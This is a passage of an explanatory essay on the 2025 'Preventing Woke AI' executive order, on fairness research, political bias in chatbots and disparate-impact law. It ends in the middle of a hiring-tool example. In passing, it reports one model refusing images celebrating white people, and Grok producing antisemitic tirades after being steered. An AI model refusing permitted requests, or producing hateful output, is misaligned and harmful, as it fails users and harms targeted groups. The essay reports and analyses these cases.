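# What AI fairness and ethics researchers warned about the "Preventing Woke AI" order

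## What does the "Preventing Woke AI" order require, and what does it leave out?

Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets rules for the artificial intelligence that US federal agencies buy. President Donald Trump signed it on 23 July 2025, the same day the White House published its AI Action Plan, a long list of policy recommendations. Under the order, an agency may buy a large language model (LLM), a model that learns from large amounts of text and writes answers to prompts, only if the developer built it to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. "Woke" is a now mostly hostile word for progressive views on race, gender and similar questions.

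Fairness researchers, who work to measure and reduce bias in AI systems, objected that the order treats their work as ideology. How far they are right depends on the wording of the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which takes up three pages in the Federal Register. It also depends on what "bias" means, because the two sides mostly use the word for different things.

### Two meanings of bias

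Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how well a system works for different groups of people, or how favourably it treats them. For example, a company might use a program to choose which job applications a recruiter will read. The program would be biased if it rejected qualified women more often than equally qualified men, perhaps because it learned from the records of a firm that mostly hired men. This can happen without anyone intending it. The company can check for bias with an audit, a structured test that compares error rates or outcomes between groups, for instance by giving the program matched applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If there is a gap, engineers can rebalance the training data, retrain the program, rewrite its instructions or change the rule that turns scores into decisions. These fixes are called bias mitigation, and they are all deliberate,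 which matters for the wording of the order.

The order's supporters worry about political bias, a lean in a model's answers towards one party or viewpoint, and there is evidence for it. NPR reporter Bobby Allyn wrote in Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) that some studies had found left-of-centre answers to certain policy questions. A year later, The Washington Post analysed chatbots' answers on about 29 sensitive issues, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign news. The analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of the issues, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time, both sides 47% of the time, and never a right-leaning view alone.

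Numbers like these establish a lean but not its cause. Experts told Allyn in 2025 that much depends on how a question is framed and which part of the internet the system is summarising. AI scholars saw no proof that any major developer had set out to produce liberal answers. Either of the two kinds of bias can also occur without the other. A hiring program can disadvantage women without producing any opinions, and a chatbot can lean left while serving every group of users equally well.

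The American legal doctrine of disparate impact is particularly relevant to algorithmic bias. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral policy does disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group, regardless of intent. The law firm Taft's *Executive Order 14281* gives the example of a high school diploma requirement for a job, which mentions no group but can shut out more people from some groups than from others. The Supreme Court first recognised the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991.

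An unequal result alone does not make a system unlawful. *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a report from the civil rights coalition The Leadership Conference, gives a version of the test in which a neutral system that harms a protected group is still lawful if it serves a substantial and important interest and no alternative design would be less discriminatory. Audits can reveal an unequal result and show whether another design would reduce it.

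### Where the order came from

Trump called for AI "free from ideological bias" in Executive Order 14179 in January 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14319*. Much of the anger behind the July order dated back to February 2024, when Google's Gemini image generator depicted the Founding Fathers as Black, Asian and Native American.

Before the signing, people familiar with the plan told The Wall Street Journal that its architects were David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's "AI czar", and Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser, according to the extract in beSpacific's *White House Prepares Executive Order Targeting ‘Woke AI’*. Sacks went to Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist known for campaigns against diversity programmes in universities and workplaces. Writing in City Journal, Rufo recalled being asked how to define "woke AI" and what principles would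 stop the government from buying it. Sacks publicly credited Rufo for the definition. Rufo answered that he had also helped to identify such ideas in the "operating constitutions" of AI systems, the documents in which developers set out the values they want a model to follow, as the Associated Press reported in The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025). His main example was Anthropic's constitution, which he thought borrowed concepts from critical race theory, a school of scholarship on how racism works through law and institutions.

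So Rufo was objecting to values that developers choose on purpose. The binding part of the order also emphasizes intention.

### The purpose section

Section 1 gives Trump's reasons for the order. It mainly targets diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a term for efforts to widen opportunity for under-represented groups, and calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI". The section says that DEI in AI includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how the races and sexes appear in a model's output, and discriminating by race or sex. It also counts as DEI the incorporation of critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

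That last group mixes political targets with ideas that fairness researchers routinely use. Unconscious bias is prejudice that people do not know they have. Systemic racism is racial disadvantage that institutions can produce without anyone intending it. Intersectionality is the idea that disadvantages combine, so an auditor may report results for Black women separately from those for Black men or white women.

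Trump supports the charge with three anecdotes, without naming any company. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Trump ends the section by acknowledging that the government should hesitate to regulate what private models do, and he bases the order on the government's duty as a buyer.

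### The binding terms

Section 2 of the order defines four terms: agency, agency head, LLM and national security system. It does not define DEI, "woke" or "ideological".

The core of the order is the two Unbiased AI Principles in Section 3. The truth-seeking principle requires an LLM to be truthful when a user wants facts or analysis, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or conflicting.

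The first sentence of the ideological neutrality principle requires the model to be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Under the second, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the outputs unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them. The second sentence therefore does not cover an unintended lean that the model picked up from its training data. A deliberate correction for algorithmic bias could break the rule, depending on whether someone regards it as an ideological judgment.

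Section 4 gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, 120 days to write guidance for agencies. Trump instructed OMB to allow for technical limitations, to leave vendors room for different approaches and to make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate. (The details took a good deal longer to reach every buyer: the Pentagon was issuing its own memo in October 2026, as Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported.)

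The guidance also had to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. A system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives along with whatever the user types. Where practicable, agencies were to avoid demanding more sensitive material, such as the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour).

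Some lawyers and former officials thought the order mild, mainly because of this disclosure route. *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025) is a podcast episode that went through the text nine days after the signing. In it, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, took the order to mean that a vendor who discloses the system prompt counts as ideologically neutral. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, similarly told the Associated Press that the order does not even forbid an ideological agenda, provided the developer discloses it.

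I think that reading is right about the second sentence of the principle but less well supported for the first. The text ties disclosure to the requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments". It doesn't say that disclosure excuses a model that manipulates its answers in favour of a dogma, so a strict agency could decide that disclosure isn't enough in that case.

The order is enforced through federal contracts, not fines, and places no obligations on developers that don't sell to the government. Every new federal contract for an LLM after the OMB guidance must require compliance with the principles. If an agency terminates a contract because the vendor broke it and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable period, the vendor must pay the cost of taking the system out of service, which the order doesn't cap. Agencies must also add these terms to existing contracts where practicable,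 and had 90 days from the guidance to adopt procedures for checking compliance.

Rozenshtein pointed out that the order's terms apply to the model the government buys, so a federal supplier could still sell the public a "WokeGPT" and the government something else. Before the signing, some people had feared a rule that would judge a company by all of its models. Some of that broader idea remains in the AI Action Plan, which recommends contracting only with *developers* who keep their systems objective and free from "top-down ideological bias" (AGORA's copy, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

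### How much the purpose section counts

Rozenshtein said the order's two halves read "as if written by two entirely different people". He speculated that the drafters used Section 1 to satisfy a political audience and then ignored it. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher, compared the second half to "ignore all prior instructions", the phrase people type to make a chatbot disregard its earlier instructions. Chilson also contrasted the order's "rhetorically pointed" introduction with its directives, which he considered light.

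Rufo read it the other way. He said the federal government will not do business with companies whose models do the things on the Section 1 list, and he quoted the list in full as though it were the test for vendors. A senior administration official gave that reading some support by calling DEI the "main" target on the day of the plan's release, FedScoop reported. In its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the White House presented the order as part of a campaign to end DEI across the federal government.

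On the text alone, Rozenshtein and Chilson have the better case, because nothing in Sections 3 or 4 makes a contract depend on whether a model uses the concept of systemic racism. But those sections are not fully separate from Section 1. The neutrality principle gives DEI as its only example of a dogma, and only Section 1 explains what DEI means for AI. A contracting officer deciding whether an instruction to avoid racial stereotypes counts as DEI would find no other guidance in the order.

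### What the order does not mention

The order does not mention disparate impact, audits or research grants. Stefan Padfield, a supporter of the order who directs a project at a free-market think tank, thought that leaving out disparate impact was a mistake. In *Trump Can Un-Woke AI By Addressing Disparate Impact* (2025), he argued that fairness metrics push developers to equalise outcomes between groups even where the differences reflect qualifications, and he wanted Trump to add an express prohibition. He also wrongly credited the order with mandating rigorous audits for political bias. Its closest provision lists "evaluations" among the documents a vendor may choose to disclose.

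Trump had addressed disparate impact three months earlier, in Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025. That order directs all agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules that include disparate-impact liability, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when it issued an opinion that disparate-impact claims under Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute, are unconstitutional. Asurint's *Disparate Impact Discrimination*, a guide for employers, explains that the opinion binds federal agencies' interpretation of the law but does not change the law itself. These measures bear much more directly on the hiring program in the earlier example than the "woke AI" order does.

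The order may not cover that program. Its binding terms apply to LLMs, which Section 2 defines by their ability to answer prompts in natural language. A tool that only scores applicants, flags suspicious benefit claims or matches faces does not fit the definition. On a plain reading, a pure image generator does not fit it either, although two of the three anecdotes in Section 1 are about images. However, Trump told OMB to specify factors for agency heads to consider when deciding whether to apply the principles to other kinds of AI and to LLMs that agencies develop themselves.

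### The separate recommendation on the NIST framework

The AI Action Plan does extend to bias work beyond LLMs. It recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a voluntary guide that organisations of any kind can use to find and manage the risks of their AI systems. It is separate from the order's purchasing terms, so an agency could comply with the whole order even if NIST left the framework unchanged.

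Of the two, the recommendation may bear more directly on fairness researchers' work, because the framework treats bias as a risk to manage. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists "fair with their harmful biases managed" among the characteristics of a trustworthy system, alongside safety, security and reliability. The Action Plan does not list fairness or harmful bias among the things to delete, but it gives no rule for distinguishing references to them from references to DEI. NIST was still working on the revision in August 2026.

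## Why do fairness researchers say the order treats bias correction as ideology?

Fairness researchers see harmful bias much as NIST's framework describes it, as a technical risk that developers can measure and manage. The argument that the order treats this work as ideology has four steps:

1. AI systems treat some groups of people measurably worse than others.
2. Finding and reducing those differences is empirical work.
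3. The order classes concepts that researchers use in that work as ideology.
4. The order therefore brands a technical practice as partisan.

The people who accused the order of treating bias correction as ideology were mainly lawyers and commentators. Fairness researchers had made the scientific part of the argument in March and April 2025, before the order existed.

### The open letter and the NIST agreement

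On 21 March 2025, four months before the order, more than 200 researchers released an open letter, *Affirming the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*. They affirmed a "scientific consensus" that AI can worsen bias and discrimination, even when its makers and users mean well. All the signatories had an academic affiliation or a PhD. They included Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who had found that facial recognition worked significantly worse for Black women, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

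The consensus the signatories described is fairly narrow. They agreed that the problem exists but wrote that its solutions are still a matter of research and policy. They also called on governments to enact guardrails, but a reader could accept every study of AI bias and still reject that recommendation.

The signatories pointed to Trump's first administration to show that the concern was bipartisan. In 2020, it made fairness and non-discrimination a principle for regulating AI, and Trump signed an order telling agencies to use AI in ways that protect civil rights. That order is apparently Executive Order 13960, which Trump cites in the "woke AI" order as the one he is building on.

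Three signatories explained their reasons in Hendrix's *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2025), a podcast interview published on 16 April. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said concern about bias is not "a partisan notion" and that a "litany of objective mathematical evidence" supports it. Her examples included speech recognition that fails on a Texan accent and healthcare software that underestimates Black patients' risks. Nathan Matias of Cornell said his interest came partly from his religious faith and that he had studied how content moderation affects religious freedom.

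Hendrix also asked about evidence that LLMs are biased against conservative views. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had worked on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called this a "really fascinating problem" but said researchers couldn't study it if they weren't allowed to talk about bias in LLMs. Pierson agreed that bias against conservatives was within the field's scope. These researchers wanted to study political bias with the same methods as other kinds of bias.

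Genevieve Smith (2025), a Berkeley researcher who also signed the letter, had complained more pointedly on 1 April, in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, that calling fairness research ideological "is itself a political and ideological stance". She was writing about the agreement that outside scientists sign to work with the US AI Safety Institute, then a part of NIST. Drawing on a report in Wired, she wrote that NIST had removed "AI fairness", "responsible AI" and "AI safety" from the skills it expected of these scientists and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". The earlier agreement had encouraged them to look for bias and discrimination in what models produce.

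The NIST agreement fits the critics' description better than the order does, because officials deleted the name of a research field from it and made "ideological bias" the priority. In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and required existing members to sign an amendment. One of the group's six task groups has "Bias Effects" in its name, but its listed work covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, not differences between groups of people.

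### The two studies in Smith's essay

Smith supported her case with two studies she had co-written. The first, *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024), tested how well ChatGPT serves people who write in different kinds of English. The researchers collected informal messages in ten varieties: Standard American, Standard British and eight less prestigious ones, including African American, Indian, Jamaican and Nigerian English. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 replied to the messages. Native speakers of each variety then rated 879 examples on five-point scales for nine qualities, such as comprehension, warmth and condescension.

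When GPT-3.5 replied without instructions to imitate the writer's style, raters found its answers to the eight less prestigious varieties 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than its answers to the two standard ones. They also rated it 9% worse at understanding messages in those eight varieties. But its replies to African American English were no more stereotyping than its replies to standard English, and raters generally found replies to varieties other than Standard American about 10% more respectful. When both models were told to imitate the writer's style, GPT-4 understood messages better than GPT-3.5, but its replies were 18% more stereotyping.

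Smith's essay presents the GPT-3.5 results as findings about "ChatGPT" and leaves out the exceptions. Both models are several generations old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

The second study, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), used 3,217 prompts that didn't specify anyone's gender, covering everyday activities, places, objects and occupations. Five open models each generated 200 images per prompt, and another model labelled the apparent gender of the people in them. That model's labels matched human labels on 228 of 229 test images. The team discarded images with no people, no recognisable gender or a mixture of men and women, which left 2,293,295.

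About 96% of the images of nursing jobs showed women, compared with 24% for money-making activities and 3% for mowing. The researchers could compare the images with US workforce statistics for 365 occupations. Where most workers are men, the models exaggerated the male majority in 79% to 88% of occupations, depending on the model. Where most workers are women, three models exaggerated the female majority more often than they reduced it, and two did the reverse. Smith's essay gives the example of financial analysts, where women hold 43.9% of US jobs but appeared in only 16% of the images.

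The size of such a gap can depend on how the researcher words the prompt. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) gives figures for an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Women made up 29.8% of the accountants in its training images, but between 5.4% and 45.2% of the accountants it drew, depending on which of four prompts the researchers used. But with every prompt, women made up a smaller share of the engineers it drew than the 20.6% in its training images.

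Much of this research is open to dispute, but the disputes are about prompts, benchmarks and sample sizes, and researchers can resolve many of them by running more tests. This supports the claim that *finding* bias is empirical work.

### Where values come in

Reducing bias is less purely empirical. The financial analysts are an easy case, because workforce statistics supply a target. A generator that showed women 44% of the time would be more accurate as well as less skewed. No equivalent statistics exist for most of the everyday scenes in the image study. An engineer who wanted to change the share of women in pictures of people mowing lawns would have to choose a target share, and that choice is a value judgment. Pierson made a similar concession in April, saying that everyone cares about fairness but people sometimes disagree about which groups to focus on.

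A value judgment needn't be partisan, though. A company that works on making its chatbot better at understanding Nigerian English has chosen to put money into one group of users, but it would be odd to call that choice a position in American politics.

### What critics said about the order itself

The order's purpose section gives the critics some support, because it lists several concepts that fairness researchers use, such as intersectionality, as part of an ideology. The same list includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". The critics mostly quoted the concepts, but this phrase is closer to naming a form of bias mitigation, since it reasonably describes what an engineer would do to correct the pictures of financial analysts.

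Danielle Davis Canty made the accusation most plainly in *The False Neutrality of Trump's 'Woke-Free' AI Plan* (5 August 2025), writing that the tools for addressing bias "are themselves redefined as a form of bias". She argued that AI learns from the records of an unequal society, so an algorithm that ignores race and gender will repeat old patterns of discrimination and label them "truth". Davis Canty is a lawyer who directs technology policy at the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, not a fairness researcher. She was describing the order and the AI Action Plan together. Her phrase fits the plan's recommendation on the NIST framework better, because that framework contains advice on managing bias, while the order mentions no tool for detecting it.

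Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who had signed the March letter, published *AI Could Never Be 'Woke'* (2025) the day after Trump signed the order. He took the order to mean that analysing bias is an attempt to engineer social outcomes. His reading goes further than the text. Trump objects there to agendas that developers build into models and doesn't mention people who analyse models for bias.

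Salvaggio also argued that all AI contains traces of ideology, and that people who adjust it introduce their own biases about what to emphasise or remove. This is hard to reconcile with the title of Smith's essay. If no model can be free of ideology, neither can a corrected one, and a supporter of the order could fairly ask why the government should pay for the correction.

Rumman Chowdhury, who formerly led machine learning ethics at Twitter, is the clearest example of a fairness researcher who criticised the order itself. Two days after the signing, when she was running the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, she told Oremus (2025), in *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means*, that political neutrality for an AI model is "not a thing". She gave the example of a chatbot that answers a question about gun control by repeating both parties' talking points or looking for a middle position.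 A typical user in Texas might find the answer liberal and a New Yorker might find it too conservative, while it would seem radical in France or Malaysia, where people take strict gun laws for granted.

Chowdhury's example shows that no answer will look neutral to everyone, but it doesn't rule out a buyer recognising a deliberate slant, such as a hidden instruction to favour one party. The order's rule on encoded judgments is about such slants, so her objection is stronger against the demand that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", which has no exception for honest disagreement about where the middle is. Her complaint also differs from Davis Canty's, because Chowdhury was saying that developers can't meet the standard, not that the order had relabelled her field.

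Samir Jain, vice president of policy at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Oremus that the order is not neutral because it rules out left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones. The order's examples do all come from the left, but its binding terms, at least on paper, prohibit "partisan or ideological judgments" of any kind. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI disliked the order's styling but found the text "pretty reasonable". He thought the main question was whether officials would focus on disclosure or end up applying ideological pressure.

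### Gemini, GPT-4 and deliberate slant

The order's supporters have a good example in Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of unlikely diversity among both Nazis and the Founding Fathers. Google apologised and reprogrammed the tool. Michigan Public reported Google's explanation that Gemini had overcorrected for diversity, including in "cases that should clearly not show a range". The false pictures therefore came from an attempt at the kind of correction that fairness researchers recommend.

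Salvaggio blamed poor testing before release. He also pointed out that, without any adjustment, the underlying data more often lead to images only of white people. In *Trump's Order Against 'Woke AI' Will Create Real Harm* (29 July 2025), Camille Stewart Gloster, a lawyer and former White House cyber official, accepted that Gemini was "a real design failure" and that the order's concern about overcorrection was valid. But she argued that developers can fix an overcorrection by testing, adjusting and retraining the model, while no amount of retraining would repair the effects of banning whole concepts from training.

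The first half of her reply is convincing because Google did change the tool, although only after users had exposed the problem publicly. Her comparison is weaker because the order does not ban concepts in training. Stewart Gloster also quoted the order as barring systems that exhibit "political or ideological bias", but that phrase does not appear in it.

There is also measured evidence of political bias. Fabio Motoki of the University of East Anglia and his co-authors gave GPT-4 political questionnaires and found that its answers aligned closely with those of the average Democrat. Motoki told Oremus that assessing a chatbot's politics "is not straightforward". On some topics, such as the need for American military supremacy, OpenAI's tools tend to be closer to Republican views. Chinasa Okolo, a Brookings Institution fellow and another signatory of the March letter, said on the day of the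 signing that people often blame a chatbot when it doesn't share their viewpoint, and that may be true of many complaints.

Motoki described three ways to reduce such a lean: limiting the training data, paying people to rate answers for neutrality, and giving the model explicit instructions. All three have been known to make answers less useful or less accurate. Deliberate steering can evidently go wrong in either political direction. Elon Musk's company xAI had instructed its Grok chatbot not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and in July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic tirades and called itself "MechaHitler".

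The order addresses deliberate steering more directly than measured bias. Its rule on encoded judgments covers only intentional ones, so Motoki's result wouldn't prove that OpenAI had broken it. A dialect audit like Fleisig's wouldn't break the rule either, because measuring a model encodes nothing in it. A standing instruction to vary the race of people in pictures is more likely to be found in violation, because it is intentional, it resembles the order's account of Gemini, and an official could easily see an ideological judgment in it.

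The claim that the order labels bias correction, a technical practice, as partisan is therefore too broad for the binding text. It is much more accurate for the purpose section and for corrections that change how a model portrays race or sex.

### The separate dispute over disparate impact

Much of the research on algorithmic bias is about unequal results that nobody intended, which disparate-impact law addresses. Padfield regretted that the order doesn't mention disparate impact, a doctrine he called "one of the most consequential mechanisms" by which ideology enters AI. In his example, developers alter a hiring program's data or outputs so that it selects more equal numbers of people from each race, and so build racial preferences into the code. He described algorithms trained to produce equal outcomes as "the very definition of a 'woke' system".

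Here Padfield, a supporter of the order, openly states the view that critics suspect its drafters hold. But he was complaining that the order does not prohibit this kind of correction, which counts against interpreting it as a prohibition.

He also overstated the law when he wrote that it often requires institutions to change outcomes until groups are statistically equal. *Disparate Impact Under Fire*, from the law firm Potomac Law, notes that business necessity is a defence. The company in his example could therefore keep its program by showing that it measured qualifications the job required.

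Trump had made a better version of the argument in Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. He wrote that the threat of liability "all but requires" businesses to consider race and balance their numbers by race. The existence of a legal defence doesn't fully answer this argument about incentives, since a cautious employer might adjust its results to avoid having to prove its case in court. Trump didn't discuss the possibility that the same fear could lead an employer to audit its software and find a fairer test that works equally well.

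Executive Order 14281 doesn't mention AI, but its policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" covers it. Trump gave enforcement a low priority and told the Attorney General to start repealing the relevant regulations under Title VI, which bars discrimination in federally funded programmes. Agencies had to review their pending cases and existing court settlements, and the Attorney General had to consider whether federal law overrides similar state laws. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition, accused Trump in *Trump’s Executive Order* of fundamentally misunderstanding the law. The law firm Hunton pointed out in *New Executive Order Seeks To Limit Disparate Impact Liability* that the order left existing discrimination law and court precedent unchanged.

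On 11 December 2025, Trump linked disparate impact to "ideological bias" in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that state laws increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias within models". His example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said may force models to produce false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. (The law is Senate Bill 24-205, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).) The order doesn't use the term "disparate impact", but "differential ... impact" means the same thing.

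This passage supports the researchers' complaint better than anything in the July order, because in it Trump cites a law against unequal treatment by algorithms as an example of ideological bias. But it came almost five months after the critics made their case, and it concerns state regulation rather than federal purchasing. The later order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to identify laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs".

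The phrase "truthful outputs" implies that a model's answers are true until someone corrects them. Correction could make a model's predictions worse if, for example, two groups really differ in how often they repay loans and a rule forces the model to give both the same average score. But the uncorrected pictures of financial analysts showed women at about a third of their real share, so a correction would have made the pictures more accurate.

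## How could a purchasing rule discourage audits, dataset work and research?

Some critics predicted that the order would have a chilling effect, in which people stop auditing models, building datasets or studying bias because they fear a penalty, even though the order doesn't forbid this work. Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under Biden, told the Associated Press in July 2025 that using contracts as leverage puts strong pressure on companies "to self-censor in order to stay in the government's good graces", as The Star reported.

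### How a vague rule can stop a lawful audit

Vendors can't confidently apply the order's standard to their own products. In *Trump's 'truth seeking' AI executive order is a complex, expensive policy* (Gross, 2025), Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, said he couldn't tell what the order is meant to prevent, beyond political speech the administration finds objectionable.

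An official then has to decide what the words mean in each case. Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) predicted that companies would in practice have to conform to the administration's ideology. A vendor that the official rules against can lose the contract if it doesn't fix the problem, and must then pay to take the model out of service. A vendor that can't predict the decision may drop anything that could attract attention, including work the order allows.

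Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor has a federal contract worth $200 million, about the maximum value of the defence contract that Elon Musk's xAI announced in July 2025. The vendor's managers think that auditing their model for racial disparities would raise the risk of losing the contract by one percentage point, an expected loss of $2 million. The audit would cost $300,000 and save the company $1 million in complaints and repairs, so without the political risk it would be worth $700,000. With that risk, the vendor expects the audit to leave it $1.3 million worse off, so it cancels the audit. It would do the same for any added risk above 0.35 percentage points.

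The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A vendor that loses a contract also avoids the cost of carrying it out, so its loss is closer to the profit it would have made. At a 20% margin, the contract is worth $40 million to the vendor, the expected loss falls to $400,000, and the audit goes ahead unless removing the model is very expensive. But the vendor counts only its own benefits, so if the audit would mainly help job applicants whom the model wrongly rejects, the calculation leaves out most of the audit's value.

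The pressure is probably greatest on small firms. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics said in FedScoop's *Vetting of 'ideological bias' in AI models in new Trump plan* (2025) that federal purchasing can affect product design, especially at smaller companies that rely more on government buyers. A large developer could sell the government a separate version, as Rozenshtein suggested, but building and maintaining one costs money, and the company might find it cheaper to apply the cautious policy to everything.

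### Fewer audits, or different ones?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the Brown University professor who had defended bias research in April, warned in July 2025 that the new policies could have a chilling effect on what agencies do to evaluate AI and manage its risks. In Government Executive's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025), he also said the policies' ambiguity "pulls all the power to decide what's acceptable into the administration" and gives it control over what companies' LLMs produce.

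His second warning is about buyers. An agency employee who proposes testing a chatbot for racial disparities doesn't risk a $200 million contract, but may have to explain to a political appointee why the test isn't DEI, so it's easier not to propose it. The AI Action Plan does give agencies some encouragement to test, because it directs NIST to publish guidelines they can use to evaluate AI systems for their own missions.

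Several people predicted more auditing. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, complained to FedScoop that developers would have to spend more on audits to satisfy "an impossible standard". Stout expected companies to be more explicit about how they check their models for neutrality. By 1 August, the Action Plan was "jolting companies to closely test their AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Defining AI Bias Challenges Companies Under New Trump AI Plan* (2025).

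These predictions are compatible with Venkatasubramanian's because they concern different audits. The companies were testing for anything the administration might construe as bias, which mostly means political bias. Asking a model thousands of questions about gun control and abortion doesn't show whether it understands Nigerian English. Such testing is also expensive, according to David Acosta, co-founder of the AI auditing company ARBOai, so money spent on it may not be available for work on algorithmic bias.

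A vendor may satisfy the transparency requirement partly by disclosing evaluations. This gives it a reason to have evaluations done, but also a reason to avoid any audit that it suspects would reveal an embarrassing gap.

### Datasets and the skin tone scale

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, asked whether a dataset that tracks racial wealth inequality over 150 years would count as "some kind of DEI", Gross reported. He thought OMB would have to settle such questions.

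The order gives a vendor some reason to worry about its training data. Agencies may buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" the two principles, and choosing data is part of developing a model. But the principles concern the model's answers and don't require developers to leave out any subject. A vendor that deleted Salib's dataset as a precaution could make its model worse at answering factual questions about wealth, which would count against it under the truth-seeking principle.

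Acosta called filtering out "overtly ideological sources" a subjective process, especially on race, gender and religion. A former senior AI official at a federal agency went further in Government Executive, arguing that the truth-seeking principle and the planned changes to NIST's framework together seem to suggest removing data on DEI, climate change and misinformation from training. That overstates the case, since the Action Plan tells NIST to edit a voluntary guide. The official would speak only anonymously, "for fear of retribution", which is better evidence of a chilling effect than the argument itself.

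The best-documented concern about this kind of work predates the order. Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, invented a scale of human skin tones that Google adopted for its image tools. It replaced a decades-old standard designed for dermatologists treating white patients. In Associated Press' *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025), published in April, Monk said he didn't think the scale was in danger, since dozens of products already used it, but he worried about future projects. Asked whether funding for similar work could fall, he answered "Absolutely", citing a shift in the political mood and pressure to get products to market quickly.

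Monk was responding instead to the House Judiciary Committee's March 2025 subpoenas of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and ten other companies over past efforts to "advance equity" in AI and to curb "harmful and biased outputs". A subpoena about old fairness work arguably discourages such work more than a purchasing rule does, because a company can't avoid a subpoena by declining to sell to the government.

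Monk also saw a limit to the chilling effect. Google wants its products to work in India, China and Africa, and he called that part of the work "kind of DEI-immune". In the earlier calculation, auditing a camera that must sell worldwide might be worth tens of millions of dollars, and a 1% risk to one contract wouldn't stop it. Work that brings a company little revenue, such as improving a model for a small group of users, is most at risk. Even there, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether managers cut the budget because of politics or a deadline.

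### Research and grants

Stewart Gloster, the former White House cyber official, predicted on 29 July 2025 that the administration's policy would advance less through sweeping legislation than through "procurement language, grant criteria, and agency-level directives". She expected calls for research proposals to include clauses about "American values", and agencies to clean up their language on race, gender and climate. Institutions might then censor themselves in ways that escape public scrutiny.

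The order covers the government's purchases of LLMs, not its grants, so a university researcher who measures dialect bias has no contract to lose under it. Officials who wanted to cut that researcher's funding would have to use other means, as the administration had already done to cancel hundreds of grants by April 2025.

The order could still affect academics indirectly. Some depend on companies for money or access to models, and a company worried about fairness work may stop supporting it. A scientist might also read the order's purpose section as a guide to what officials dislike and leave "intersectionality" out of a grant proposal. Such self-censorship is plausible but hard to test, because there is no record of studies that were never proposed.

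### Would fixing a hiring tool break the rule?

Suppose an agency buys an LLM to shortlist job applicants. It shortlists 60 of 200 applicants (30%) from one group and 36 of 200 (18%) from another, so the second group's rate is 0.6 times the first's. Under the four-fifths guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign that a selection method may be harming a group. If applicants from both groups had the same chance of selection, a gap this large would occur by luck only about one time in 200.

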